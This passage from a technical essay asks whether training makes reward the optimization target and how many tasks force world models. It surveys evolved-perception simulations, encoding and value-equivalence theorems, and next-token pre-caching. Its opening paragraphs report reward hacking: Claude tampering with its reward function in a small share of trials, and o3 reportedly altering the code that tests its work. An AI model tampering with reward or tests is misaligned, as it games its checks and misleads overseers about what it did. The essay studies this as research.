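A separate objection is that training can produce a policy that responds to reward while it acts. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's essay, includes an example with two slot machines, one of which always pays. A network with no input learns to choose the left machine and keeps choosing it after the payouts swap. A network with memory, which receives its past rewards as input and trains through many such swaps, switches to the other machine after a few failures, even with its weights frozen. The same training method produced both networks, but the second one's behavior is much more like the pursuit of reward.

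Evidence from current models is mixed. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to tamper with its reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner now considers models that optimize for reward more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. One reader replied that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to aim to "solve the task", where solving it means something closer to earning reward than to doing what the user intended, and can include tampering with the code that tests their work.

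Either kind of agent would learn what the casings mean, because that knowledge raises the reward whatever the agent's goal is. But a policy that pursues reward can also use knowledge of how the grader works. If Christiano is right, training on many short tasks with imperfect graders should also select for knowledge of the graders, even if none of the tasks is about grading.

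## Selection on one task and on many: the debate over evolved perception

Like training, natural selection tends to keep whatever improves an organism's results, even if the organism has no interest in finding things out. Cognitive scientists disagree about whether this process leads to accurate perception. One group tested the question by giving simulated organisms between one and 2,000 tasks, each a single choice. The world model at issue represents the current state, such as how salty a pool is.

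### The interface theory

The psychologist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues hold that evolution shaped perception to guide useful behaviour, and that what we perceive generally does not resemble the world. They call this the *interface theory of perception*, after the desktop interface of a computer. A file's icon may be blue and sit in the corner of the screen, but the file itself has no colour and is stored elsewhere. The icon is useful because it leaves out the details of how the file is stored.

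They argue that perception can affect evolution only through survival and reproduction. If two states of the world have the same consequences for an organism, it gains nothing by telling them apart. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) rejects the theory but illustrates it with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs die if the water is too salty or too fresh. An accurate observer would see the freshest and saltiest pools as opposites, but they are equally bad for eggs, so the theory predicts that they will look alike to the frog.

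In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) tested the argument with simulated agents competing for territory. In one game, each of three territories held between 1 and 100 units of food. The payoff was highest at 50 units and fell on either side. One kind of agent saw the exact quantity. Another saw three colours, for low, medium and high quantities. A third also saw three colours, but these stood for good, middling and poor payoffs, so 20 units and 80 units looked the same. Agents lost some of their payoff for the information they used.

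The agents that saw exact quantities took over when using information reduced their expected payoff little or not at all. When it reduced that payoff by more than about 4.3%, the agents that saw payoffs took over instead. The agents with ordered colours died out whenever agents that saw payoffs were present, although both kinds used the same amount of information. Mark and colleagues conclude only that selection *can* eliminate accurate perception.

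A later paper, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), adds a theorem showing that an organism maximising its expected payoff consistently does better than one estimating the true state of the world. Berke and colleagues respond that such proofs share the key assumptions of the simulations, which gave each organism only one goal.

### A frog with two goals

Berke and colleagues accept that selection rewards only payoff. But the frog in their example also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. If the freshest and saltiest pools look alike to the frog, it will often go to the wrong one for food.

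A small calculation shows how a second goal can change which perception is best. Suppose the frog always has four pools to choose from: fresh, mildly brackish, strongly brackish and very salty. Its eggs hatch in either brackish pool, and the larvae live only in the fresh one. The frog sees only two colours, so it must sort the pools into two groups. It knows which group is better for its current goal and picks a pool from that group at random.

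| What the frog can tell apart | Success with eggs | Success with food | Average if both goals are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackish pools from the two extremes | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| The fresh pool from the rest | 67% | 100% | 83% |
| Whichever of these suits the current goal | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the frog only laid eggs, selection would favour the first perception. If it used the pools equally often for both purposes, the best single perception would be the second, which preserves the order of the pools from fresh to salty. The first perception would be better again if eggs accounted for more than 60% of the frog's choices.

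The last row shows why the argument needs two premises. The organism must have several largely independent goals, and its perception must stay the same when its goal changes. If the second premise fails, the frog can see the pools one way when it is hungry and another way when it is ready to lay. It then does better than any frog with a single perception, so selection need not favour a perception that preserves the order.

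### From one task to 2,000

Berke and colleagues tested this reasoning in an evolutionary simulation modelled on the ones that had supported the interface theory. The world contained 11 resources, numbered from 1 to 11, and each agent saw every resource as either red or green. A *payoff function* specified what each resource was worth for a particular task. None of these functions rose or fell steadily from resource 1 to resource 11, because perception tuned to such a function would automatically preserve the order of the resources.

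Each simulation began with 1,000 agents whose colour assignments were random. In each generation, every agent made 100 choices. Each time, it faced between 2 and 11 of the resources and a payoff function drawn from the set for that simulation. It knew the function, worked out which colour was worth more on average, and took a resource of that colour. Agents then reproduced in proportion to their total payoff. Offspring inherited their parent's colour assignments, except that each of the 11 assignments had a 0.1% chance of flipping. Each simulation lasted 1,500 generations, and Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each number of payoff functions.

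They counted a perception as accurate, or *veridical*, if it preserved the order of the resources, with all the reds on one side of some point and all the greens on the other. With one payoff function, a veridical perception was the most common at the end of only 8% of simulations, mostly those in which the best resources happened to lie towards one end of the scale. The figure was 12% with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. Only about 1% of the possible colour assignments preserve the order, so this result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

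Longer goals cannot explain the change either. Each choice produced its payoff immediately and had no effect on the next one, so an agent had no reason to learn anything for later use. It also couldn't learn, because its perception was fixed for life. Even in the simulations with 2,000 payoff functions, no agent encountered more than 100 of them. The pressure towards order-preserving perception came from the range of tasks the whole lineage encountered over many generations, much as gradient descent accumulates small corrections from many batches.

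The variety of tasks mattered more than the number. In a second set of simulations, Berke and colleagues used only two payoff functions and varied how much they overlapped. Order-preserving perception won about 10% of the time when the two functions were nearly identical, 91% of the time when they overlapped by about half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth. The randomly drawn functions in the main simulations were often similar to one another, which helps explain why going from one function to five made so little difference.

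However, the agents were always given the worth of each resource for the current task, so selection only had to supply a way of seeing which resources were in front of them. The simulations therefore don't show that many short tasks would also teach an agent the results of its actions.

### Could perception change with the goal?

Hoffman and Singh had considered multiple goals a decade earlier, in *Computational evolutionary perception* (2012). They saw "no principled reason why" adding payoff functions should lead to accurate perception, and left the question open until someone had built detailed models. Berke and colleagues knew of only two later papers on Hoffman's theory that addressed the issue. One was Martínez's *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, which offers a family of counterexamples.

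Hoffman's co-authors Singh and Prakash give another reply in *Exploring the interface theory of perception*. They argue that a separate perceptual representation for every goal would take too many resources, while a single one for all goals would serve each badly. They conclude that organisms probably evolved several representations, each for a group of similar goals.

Berke and colleagues doubt that human perception can switch in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer, even after you have measured both. Some experiments seemed to show that wearing a heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper, but the effect vanished when experimenters gave people another explanation for wearing it. Goals can still affect what people attend to and how they act on what they see. Psychologists disagree about whether goals affect perception itself, so Berke and colleagues make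 their conclusion conditional on goals not affecting it.

The two-function simulations suggest that the compromise would help the interface theory only if each group of goals were very narrow. Even goals that overlapped by half usually led to order-preserving perception when they had to share a representation. But an organism with such narrow groups would need a great many representations, which Singh and Prakash wanted to avoid.

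The outcome is less clear when resources differ in more than one respect. Singh and Prakash say that when a payoff depends on several features of the world, the best perception will usually mix those features so thoroughly that nobody could recover them separately. Berke and colleagues expect their result to hold as long as tasks far outnumber the dimensions an organism can perceive, but they accept that each dimension could specialise in one task if dimensions outnumber tasks. They did not simulate either case.

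The two sides also make different assumptions about which tasks an organism is likely to face. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* treats all possible payoff functions as equally likely, and proves that those that preserve the world's structure have probability zero. But in nearly all of these functions, the payoff jumps at random from one quantity to the next. Berke and colleagues assume that similar quantities usually have similar payoffs, and they concede that without this assumption selection would not favour any way of seeing over another. Their assumption seems much more realistic, since a pool slightly saltier than ideal is usually still a decent place for eggs.

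### When the environment changes

An organism with only one goal might still need accurate perception if its environment changes. Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception*, imagine sparrows that feed on worms. Because sparrows catch the bigger worms, a mutation that makes worms smaller spreads quickly. A sparrow that sees the number and size of the worms can move to a better patch, while one that sees only how good a patch is by the old standard will keep looking for the same number of worms as before.

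Their first model has two features of the environment that rise and fall over time, $x = a\cos t$ and $y = b\cos \varepsilon t$. The true payoff is

$$U = x + y - \frac{xy}{I}$$

where $I$ sets how strongly the two features interact. One organism perceives payoff directly, but its estimate stays at the value that was correct at the start. The other perceives $x$ and $y$ and adds them, ignoring the interaction. With $a = b = 1$, $I = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the second organism's error never exceeds 0.1. The first begins with no error, but by $t = 0.34$ it is already doing worse than the second, and its error later grows to almost 4.

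This comparison is somewhat unfair to the interface theory, because the first organism never updates its estimate. Singh and Prakash had already answered a similar objection from the psychologist John Hummel, who asked what would happen if the ideal quantity of a resource were 50 today and 75 tomorrow. They replied that an interface could, in principle, adapt as quickly as accurate perception. That depends on whether perception itself can change. An organism that sees 25 and 75 as the same colour can relearn what that colour is worth, but this will not help it choose between them. It needs to see them differently, and if perception is fixed for life, that takes further generations of selection.

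In their second model, Angelucci and colleagues ask how many of the $N$ relevant features of its environment an organism should know about. Ignorance does harm when the environment changes, but each further piece of knowledge costs more than the last. If $f$ harmful changes occur in each generation, each does average damage $w$, and $c$ is the unit cost of information, the best number of features to know is

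$$K = N\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{c}{fw}}\right)$$

If $c$ and $w$ are equal, an organism that faces four harmful changes per generation should know roughly half the features, and one that faces a hundred should know roughly 90%. Angelucci and colleagues describe their modelling as a sketch. The model leaves out beneficial changes, and every population in it eventually dies out, so knowledge can only delay extinction.

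### How accurate is "veridical"?

The simulations use a weak definition of "veridical", which Berke and colleagues took from earlier work to assess the interface theory on its own terms. After evolving with 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of agents had divided the scale almost evenly, with five resources in one colour and six in the other. Such an agent can tell resource 1 from resource 11, but it can't tell 1 from 5. Identifying one resource out of 11 takes about 3.5 bits, and two colours can carry at most one bit.

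Hoffman and his colleagues also make the much more radical claim that space, time and physical objects belong only to our perception. Singh and Prakash argue that a representation can be broadly useful because it suits many goals, without being true. The simulations cannot settle that dispute, because they are built on the assumption that the world contains resources in a real order. But a world model in the sense used here does not have to resemble the world, as long as it carries enough information for someone to recover the world's state.

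How much information an evolved perception carries depends on the organism's goals and its perceptual capacity. In the two-goal example, the frog with the best single perception can't distinguish a brackish pool from one salty enough to kill its eggs. If it could perceive a third colour, it could distinguish fresh, brackish and very salty pools and succeed at both goals every time. It would still gain nothing by telling the two brackish pools apart, because its eggs hatch equally well in both. A general theorem about encodings makes this limit precise.

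## What a training distribution forces a shared encoding to keep apart

The frog could treat its two brackish pools as one because neither its eggs nor its food depended on the difference. The same reasoning applies to language models if we count each next-word prediction as a separate task. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) derives exactly how much a model must lose by treating different situations as the same. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Dalla Riva acknowledges that he assembled the result from standard facts of information theory. "World model" here again means knowledge of the current state.

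### The cost of merging two states

A *world state* is whatever the text depends on, such as which drug a patient takes. An *encoding* gives each state a code, and it *merges* two states if they get the same code. The *context* is the text before the next word, such as a question about the patient. A *decoder* predicts the next word using only the code and the context.

Suppose two states are equally likely. In one context, the next word is "yes" with probability 0.9 in the first state and 0.1 in the second, and otherwise it is "no". If the encoding keeps the states apart, the decoder can predict 0.9 or 0.1 as appropriate. Its average log loss, measured in bits (with logarithms to base 2), is then

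$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469$$

The loss of 0.469 bits is unavoidable because the state does not fully determine the word. If the encoding merges the states, the decoder has to make the same prediction in both. The best shared prediction is 0.5, which gives a loss of 1 bit. Merging therefore increases the loss by $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits each time this context occurs.

Dalla Riva's theorem extends this calculation to any number of states and contexts. The best loss attainable with an encoding $p$ is

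$$L^*(p) = H(Y \mid C, W) + \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\sum_x \pi_x\, \mathrm{JS}_x(c)\right]$$

where $Y$ is the next word, $C$ is the context and $W$ is the state. The first term is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows both the context and the state, and no encoding can reduce it. In the second term, $\pi_x$ is the probability that the state has code $x$, and $\mathrm{JS}_x(c)$ is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, a measure of how much the next-word probabilities differ among the states that share this code. The outer average runs over the contexts in training.

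The proof starts with the decoder's best prediction for each code, which is the average of the merged states' next-word probabilities, weighted by how likely each state is. Using this average instead of a state's true probabilities adds a loss equal to the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the true probabilities and the average. Averaging this loss over the merged states gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In the example, each state's divergence from the 50–50 prediction is 0.531 bits.

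The Jensen-Shannon divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the merged states have identical next-word probabilities. So the excess loss is zero exactly when the encoding merges only states that have the same next-word probabilities in every training context. We call such states *training-equivalent*.

Suppose each of the exam model's patients takes warfarin, apixaban (a newer blood thinner) or neither, and every question concerns bleeding. If the right answers are always the same for both drugs, the model can treat the drugs as one without increasing its loss. Now suppose engineers add a question about whether vitamin K reverses the drug's effect. It does for warfarin but not for apixaban, so a model that still merges the two drugs has a higher loss on that question than one that distinguishes them.

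This condition does not depend on log loss. *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva's companion preprint on perception, proves a similar result for organisms that estimate quantities and are penalized by the square of their error. Merging two equally likely states then raises the expected loss by a quarter of the squared difference between their values, averaged over tasks. If the quantity is the probability of "yes" in the example above, the increase is $0.8^2/4 = 0.16$. The size of the penalty changes, but it is still zero only if no task distinguishes the states.

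### Where the horizon went

The formula contains only the probabilities of the states, the frequencies of the contexts, and the probabilities of the next word, and does not include the task's horizon. Each prediction takes one step, and the system making it needs no goals. An optimal encoding keeps two states apart if one-word questions distinguish them, but may merge them if the training tasks never do, even if those tasks run for a thousand steps.

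The horizon can still matter indirectly, because short tasks may leave out differences that show up only later. If two drugs have the same effects for a week and every question concerns the first day, the drugs are training-equivalent. But a short question about the second week would separate them, without requiring the model to wait a week or have goals that extend that far.

Narrow questions can also add up to a detailed encoding. Suppose there are 1,000 states and a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which can be answered with one bit of information about the state. Each question divides the states at random, so any two states have a 50% chance of getting different answers. Of the 499,500 pairs of states, about 490 on average would still be training-equivalent after 10 questions, and fewer than one after 20. After 30 questions, there would almost certainly be none left, and an optimal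 encoding would need a different code for each state.

Real questions are usually much less varied than this. Thirty questions about bleeding might all divide the patients in the same way, and the encoding would then need no more distinctions for all thirty than for one.

Dalla Riva also proves that adding tasks can separate states that were previously equivalent, but cannot make equivalent any states that the old tasks distinguished. This holds only if the old tasks stay in the mix. His statement of the result also allows new tasks to replace the old ones entirely, and in that case it fails. In his comparison of generalists with specialists, a generalist encoding with no excess loss on an even mixture of tasks also has none on any individual task, while a specialist that merges two states has excess loss on every other task that distinguishes them.

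### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes one encoding for all tasks, much as Berke and colleagues assumed that the frog sees a pool the same way whatever its goal. Dalla Riva argues that a language model with frozen weights meets this condition because the same weights process every question. A *mixture-of-experts* model sends each word through only some parts of the network, but it also meets the condition because the text alone determines which parts it uses. If engineers fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each task, the condition fails, and each copy may merge inputs that its own task does not require it to distinguish.

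But frozen weights guarantee a single encoding only in a weak sense. Dalla Riva counts two states as distinct if the model's predictions differ between them in the training contexts, wherever in the network the difference arises. A network with a thousand separate circuits, one for each question, could therefore satisfy the theorem as well as a network with a single representation of the patient. If the question came before the case notes, the network could extract only the fact needed to answer it.

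To answer optimally, a network with a small memory that reads the notes before it sees the question has to keep every distinction that any of the questions might depend on. A memory that keeps all of these distinctions is much closer to what people usually mean by a world model.

Dalla Riva also claims that in-context learning cannot enlarge the set of states a frozen model can tell apart. This is true by definition, because he defines that set as the states the model distinguishes under at least one possible prompt. A prompt can still supply a fact that the weights lack.

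The formula also assumes that the encoding has access to the true state. A real language model has to infer the state from text, and no amount of text can separate two states that produce exactly the same text. If every description of one wine fits another equally well, only a different kind of data, such as a chemical measurement, could force a model to distinguish them.

Most importantly, the theorem describes the optimum, which gradient descent may not reach. Dalla Riva proves that, with enough data, an encoding with nearly optimal training loss merges only training-equivalent states. However, he assumes the best possible decoder for every encoding, which real training does not supply, and he regards the bound on the amount of data as mainly conceptual. A trained model can also keep a distinction but fail to use it. Letting the model write out its reasoning may then help, but cannot restore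 a distinction that the encoding has lost.

### A test with brackets

Dalla Riva tested the idea on very small transformers trained to predict source code in Lisp, a programming language that relies heavily on nested brackets. He removed the brackets from part of the training code and varied the size of that part. No label indicated whether the brackets in a passage were balanced. He then measured how much better each model predicted real code than the same code with its brackets shuffled.

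The difference in log loss was, unsurprisingly, about zero for the model trained without brackets. It was 0.46 when a tenth of the code kept them and 0.78 when all of it did, so a tenth of the code was enough to produce more than half of the full effect.

The models had therefore learned something about brackets, although they weren't trained to classify them. But shuffling also breaks simple local patterns, such as an opening bracket just before a word. The models may have learned these patterns rather than how to track nesting.

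### The simplest optimal encoding

An encoding can also keep distinctions that training never uses, since keeping them does not raise the loss. Dalla Riva measures an encoding's complexity by the entropy of its codes, roughly the average number of bits needed to record a state's code. He proves that the simplest encoding with no excess loss merges two states exactly when they are training-equivalent.

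Suppose a third of the exam model's patients take warfarin, a third take apixaban and a third take neither. An encoding that distinguishes all three groups has a complexity of 1.58 bits, while one that merges the two drug groups has 0.92 bits. If every question is about bleeding, both are optimal and the second is simpler. Once training includes the question about vitamin K, only the three-group encoding is optimal.

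The minimum complexity depends on the tasks rather than on the size of the model. A network trained only on the bleeding questions does not need to separate the two drugs, however large it is. If it used the simplest optimal encoding, it would fail on questions about vitamin K.

It is unclear how closely real networks follow this pattern. Dalla Riva treats simplicity as an additional assumption and leaves open whether gradient descent favors simple encodings strongly enough to discard unused distinctions.

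### Value equivalence

A parallel result in reinforcement learning concerns the other kind of world model, knowledge of the results of actions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. For each state and action, the model predicts the immediate reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. The agent uses these predictions to evaluate a policy $\pi$ through *Bellman updates*:

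$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

The function $v$ gives each state a number rating how good it is. $A$ is the action the policy chooses in state $s$, $S'$ is the state that follows, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The update estimates the value of $s$ by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of $S'$. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and functions if they produce the same updates for all of them.

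Suppose a drug cures 50% of patients, leaves 30% unchanged and makes 20% worse. If the agent uses only one function, equal to 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise, it can plan equally well with a model that predicts a 50% chance of a cure and no chance of getting worse. If it also uses a function equal to −1 for getting worse and 0 otherwise, the model has to get the 20% right too. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so only the true model meets both requirements.

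Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models. If the true model is among the candidates, it is the only one left once there are enough of both. They also bound how quickly the set shrinks. In an environment with ten states and four actions, a model has 360 free numbers for the probabilities of the next states. If it must give correct results for four independent policies and five independent functions, at most 200 remain free, and with ten functions none do. A single policy cannot isolate the true model, however many functions the agent uses, because it involves only one action or one mixture of actions in each state.

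Unlike Dalla Riva's formula, this one contains the horizon. When $\gamma = 0$, the function $v$ drops out, and the model's predictions about the next state no longer matter. A fully myopic agent needs to know only its immediate reward. But many one-step tasks could have the same effect as long-term values if each scored the next state differently, since each scoring rule would then take the place of $v$. A system that had to predict the expected score of every action under enough independent rules would need to know the true probabilities of the next states.

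The result also depends on which functions are allowed. Grimm and colleagues allow any function of the state, but an agent with a single reward may use a much narrower range. Suppose the colour of the walls affects nothing else in the environment. If the reward and the agent's policies ignore the colour, the values of those policies do not depend on it either, so the model can predict the colour wrongly without affecting its estimates of those values.

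Grimm and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an agent with limited capacity need not waste it on irrelevant details. In their experiments on small navigation and control problems, models fitted to values generally led to better policies than models fitted to predict the next state, especially when the models had very little capacity. A later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), likewise criticises classical methods for modelling aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task. But the same finding is a reason to doubt that training on a single task will produce a broad world model.

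### Do broadly trained models converge?

If many tasks leave few acceptable encodings, separately trained models should resemble one another. Minyoung Huh and colleagues made this argument in 2024 as part of their *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that increasingly capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. According to their *multitask scaling hypothesis*, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should leave models less room to differ. The theorems above make this conjecture about real networks more plausible, but they do not establish that training finds the representations it describes.

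Huh and colleagues supported the broader hypothesis with evidence that language models and vision models become more similar as they become more capable. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that much of this measured convergence was an artefact of scale. When networks represent each item with a large number of values, some similarity scores can be well above zero even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also typically compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score highly by chance.

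To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image, so that any remaining similarity was due to chance. They recalculated the best match after each shuffle and counted only similarity above a high percentile of these scores. They tested 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images. For one common measure of overall similarity, the correction reduced the correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45.

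Another measure was much less affected by the correction, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. For each item, it counts how many of the ten most similar items in one model are also among the ten most similar in the other. Unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours on average. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They describe this as a refinement of the original hypothesis rather than a refutation.

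You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They connected all the items in each model's representation by the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also tended to rise with capability after the same correction, but the trend weakened as they required the lengths of the links to match more closely.

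Dalla Riva believes his theorem accounts for this kind of pattern, since it determines which states an optimal encoding must keep apart but not how far apart. That claim goes further than his proof, because two encodings can separate exactly the same states and still have different states as neighbours. He establishes the geometry that would make the neighbours match, but only in a special case with linear encodings. The experiments also leave the multitask scaling hypothesis largely untested, because both groups compared models by capability and neither varied the number of training tasks while holding model size and the amount of data fixed.

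## What a one-step task demands: choosing an action versus predicting an outcome

In Grimm and colleagues' framework, a fully myopic agent needs to know only its immediate reward. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents whose goals must all be met at the next step. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, nobody could use its choices to narrow down any of the probabilities in its environment. This is the strongest formal argument that short goals need no world model. "World model" here means knowledge of the results of actions, since the agents in the theorem can already see the current state in full.

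### Choosing needs only a ranking

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states. $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and it never changes. A goal is a set $Y$ of acceptable states, and the agent succeeds if the very next state is in the set. From state $s_0$, the best action is therefore

$$a^*(s_0, Y) = \arg\max_a P(s_1 \in Y \mid s_0, a)$$

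Suppose a robot faces a lamp with two unreliable buttons. Button A leaves the lamp lit with probability 0.9 and button B with probability 0.2. The robot should press A if the goal is a lit lamp and B if the goal is a dark one. The same choices would be right if the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.50, or 0.02 and 0.01, so someone who saw only the robot's choices could not work out either probability.

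To prove the general result, Richens and colleagues first note that an optimal agent needs only a list of best actions, one for each starting state and each set of acceptable states. Any such list is also optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effect, because every action there is equally good for every goal. In such an environment, the probability of moving from one state to another can be anything from 0 to 1, so the list doesn't rule out any value of any transition probability.

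The conclusion does not require an environment in which actions make no difference. Suppose the next state comes from the true probabilities only 1% of the time, and otherwise from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the action. For every goal, the actions keep their original ranking. If the lamp lights 30% of the time under the fixed distribution, button A now lights it with probability 0.306 and button B with probability 0.299. Someone who knew that the buttons differed could learn from the robot's choices which one was more likely to light the lamp, but not how likely either was to light it.

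### How longer goals reveal the numbers

Goals with several steps can reveal the probabilities. Suppose the robot can choose between two goals for its next ten presses of button A: the lamp lights at most $k$ times, or it lights more than $k$ times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. When $k$ is 8, "more than 8" is the better choice, with a 74% chance of success. When $k$ is 9, "at most 9" is better, with a 65% chance. The robot's choice changes at 9, so Richens and colleagues' procedure gives an estimate of $(9 - 0.5)/10 = 0.85$. With 100 presses, the choice changes at 90 and the estimate is 0.895.

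Their main theorem applies this method to agents that are less than optimal. Suppose an agent can pursue any goal made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

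A hundred presses correspond to 201 sub-goals. If the true probability is 0.9, the error is at most 0.03 for an optimal agent and about 0.042 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. So even a mediocre agent must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For the agents trained on the most data, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.032 with goals of depth 100. But those agents already planned with an explicit model, so the experiment tested whether the procedure could recover a model, not whether training produces one.

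*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. For random policies, the proof requires a failure rate $\delta$ below one half, and the error shrinks more slowly.

The long horizon matters here because it allows finely graded choices. A one-step task can do the same if it includes a reward of known size. Suppose a lit lamp is worth 1, and the robot can either press A or take a guaranteed reward. If it presses A when the guaranteed reward is 0.85 but takes the reward when it is 0.95, the probability that A lights the lamp must lie between these values. The theorem about one-step goals does not cover this case, because its goals can only succeed or fail and it includes no guaranteed rewards.

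### Predicting needs the numbers

Now suppose the system has to predict whether the lamp will light after each press, and training scores it by log loss. If the true probability is 0.9 and the system predicts 0.9, its average loss is again the unavoidable 0.469 bits. If it predicts 0.6, its loss is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.6 - 0.1\log_2 0.4 = 0.795$$

The table compares three systems that would all choose the right button for either goal.

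| Predicted chance of a lit lamp (A, B) | Right button for both goals? | Log loss on A, in bits | Log loss on B, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.20 | Yes | 0.469 | 0.722 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | Yes | 0.795 | 0.854 |
| 0.51, 0.50 | Yes | 0.977 | 1.000 |

Training on predictions favors the first system over the third, but training on choices alone does not. If the training data cover every action in every state, only predicting the true probabilities achieves the lowest possible loss. This agrees with the excess-loss theorem, which does not include the task's horizon.

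A complete one-step model is also enough for much longer plans. In the environments that Richens and colleagues consider, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so a system can chain one-step predictions. The probability that the lamp lights on three presses of A in a row is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, and a system could work this out without training on any task longer than one step. A one-step task can require a complete model of the results of single actions or almost none, depending on whether the system has to predict outcomes or only choose an action.

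### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem about one-step goals concerns what an optimal policy must contain, not what training on many environments produces. An agent could have an accurate model that cannot be inferred from its choices.

There is some reason to expect a network trained on varied one-step goals to learn transition probabilities. If each goal is a set of acceptable states, an environment with 20 states has about a million possible goals. A list of the best action for each goal and starting state would have about 21 million entries. With five actions, a table of transition probabilities has only 1,900 independent numbers, and an agent can use it for any goal by adding up the probabilities of the acceptable states. A network trained on a sample of the goals might therefore do better on the rest if it learned something like the table. However, it could learn distorted probabilities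 that still rank the actions correctly, and the theorem gives no reason to expect accurate ones.

The theorem also assumes a single, fixed environment. An agent trained in a thousand buildings with different lamps might have to work out from recent presses which kind of lamp it faces, even if each goal concerned only the next press.

Richens and colleagues caution that their main theorem proves that a capable agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

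### Is next-word prediction a one-step task?

Language models learn by predicting text under log loss, the more demanding of the two one-step tasks. But Carlsmith warned against treating each prediction as a separate episode, because the computation a model does at one word also helps it predict later words.

A transformer processes text one position at a time, with one word at each position. (Strictly, the units are *tokens*, which are often parts of words.) At each position, the network computes a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, and uses it to predict the next word. Through a mechanism called *attention*, the network uses the hidden states at earlier positions to compute those at later ones.

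Training adds up the losses at all positions. Let $\theta_i$ be the network's weights as used at position $i$, and let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$. The total gradient is

$$\nabla L = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} L_j$$

When $j = i$, the term adjusts the computation at a position to improve the prediction made there, and when $j > i$, it does so to improve a later prediction. A passage of 64 words has 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second, but these counts don't measure the terms' relative strength.

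A loss in one passage cannot affect the computation in another, so the incentivized episode, in Carlsmith's sense, is no longer than the passage the network processes at once. The text is also fixed during pretraining, so whatever word the model predicts, the next word it receives is the one the author wrote. This is called *teacher forcing*. Training can therefore favor preparing information for later predictions, but it cannot favor predicting a word for its effect on the text that follows.

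### Preparing for later words

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, give two explanations of why earlier hidden states help with later predictions. According to the *pre-caching* hypothesis, the network computes some things only because they will be useful later. According to the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, it computes what the next word requires, and the results happen to be useful at later positions too.

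To distinguish them, Wu and colleagues used *myopic training*, which prevents a later loss from changing the computation of earlier hidden states. Later positions can still use those states, but training no longer shapes them to improve later predictions. If ordinary training produces a much better model than myopic training, pre-caching must be important.

The first experiment used a task in which pre-caching should help. Each position contains a random number $x$. The correct output is usually $x$ itself, but with probability $p$ it is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network can do this by calculating each sine when the number appears and adding up the previous ten when it needs the sum. A myopic network has no reason to calculate the sines in advance, so it must calculate all ten at once.

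When $p$ was 1, the ordinary network had a loss of 0.0074, while the myopic network's loss was 1.26, no better than always answering zero. When $p$ was 0.01, about 90% of the sines were never used, but the ordinary network still learned to calculate them. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network. The pressure to prepare therefore came from the average over training.

The effect was much smaller on real text. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture and 124 million parameters. Ordinary training gave a loss of 3.28 and myopic training 3.40. A network that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network still got about 94% of the ordinary network's benefit from context. They also estimated that the ordinary network's loss on the next word would fall by only 0.02 if its computations could ignore later words. At this size, preparing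 for later words seems to interfere very little with predicting the next one.

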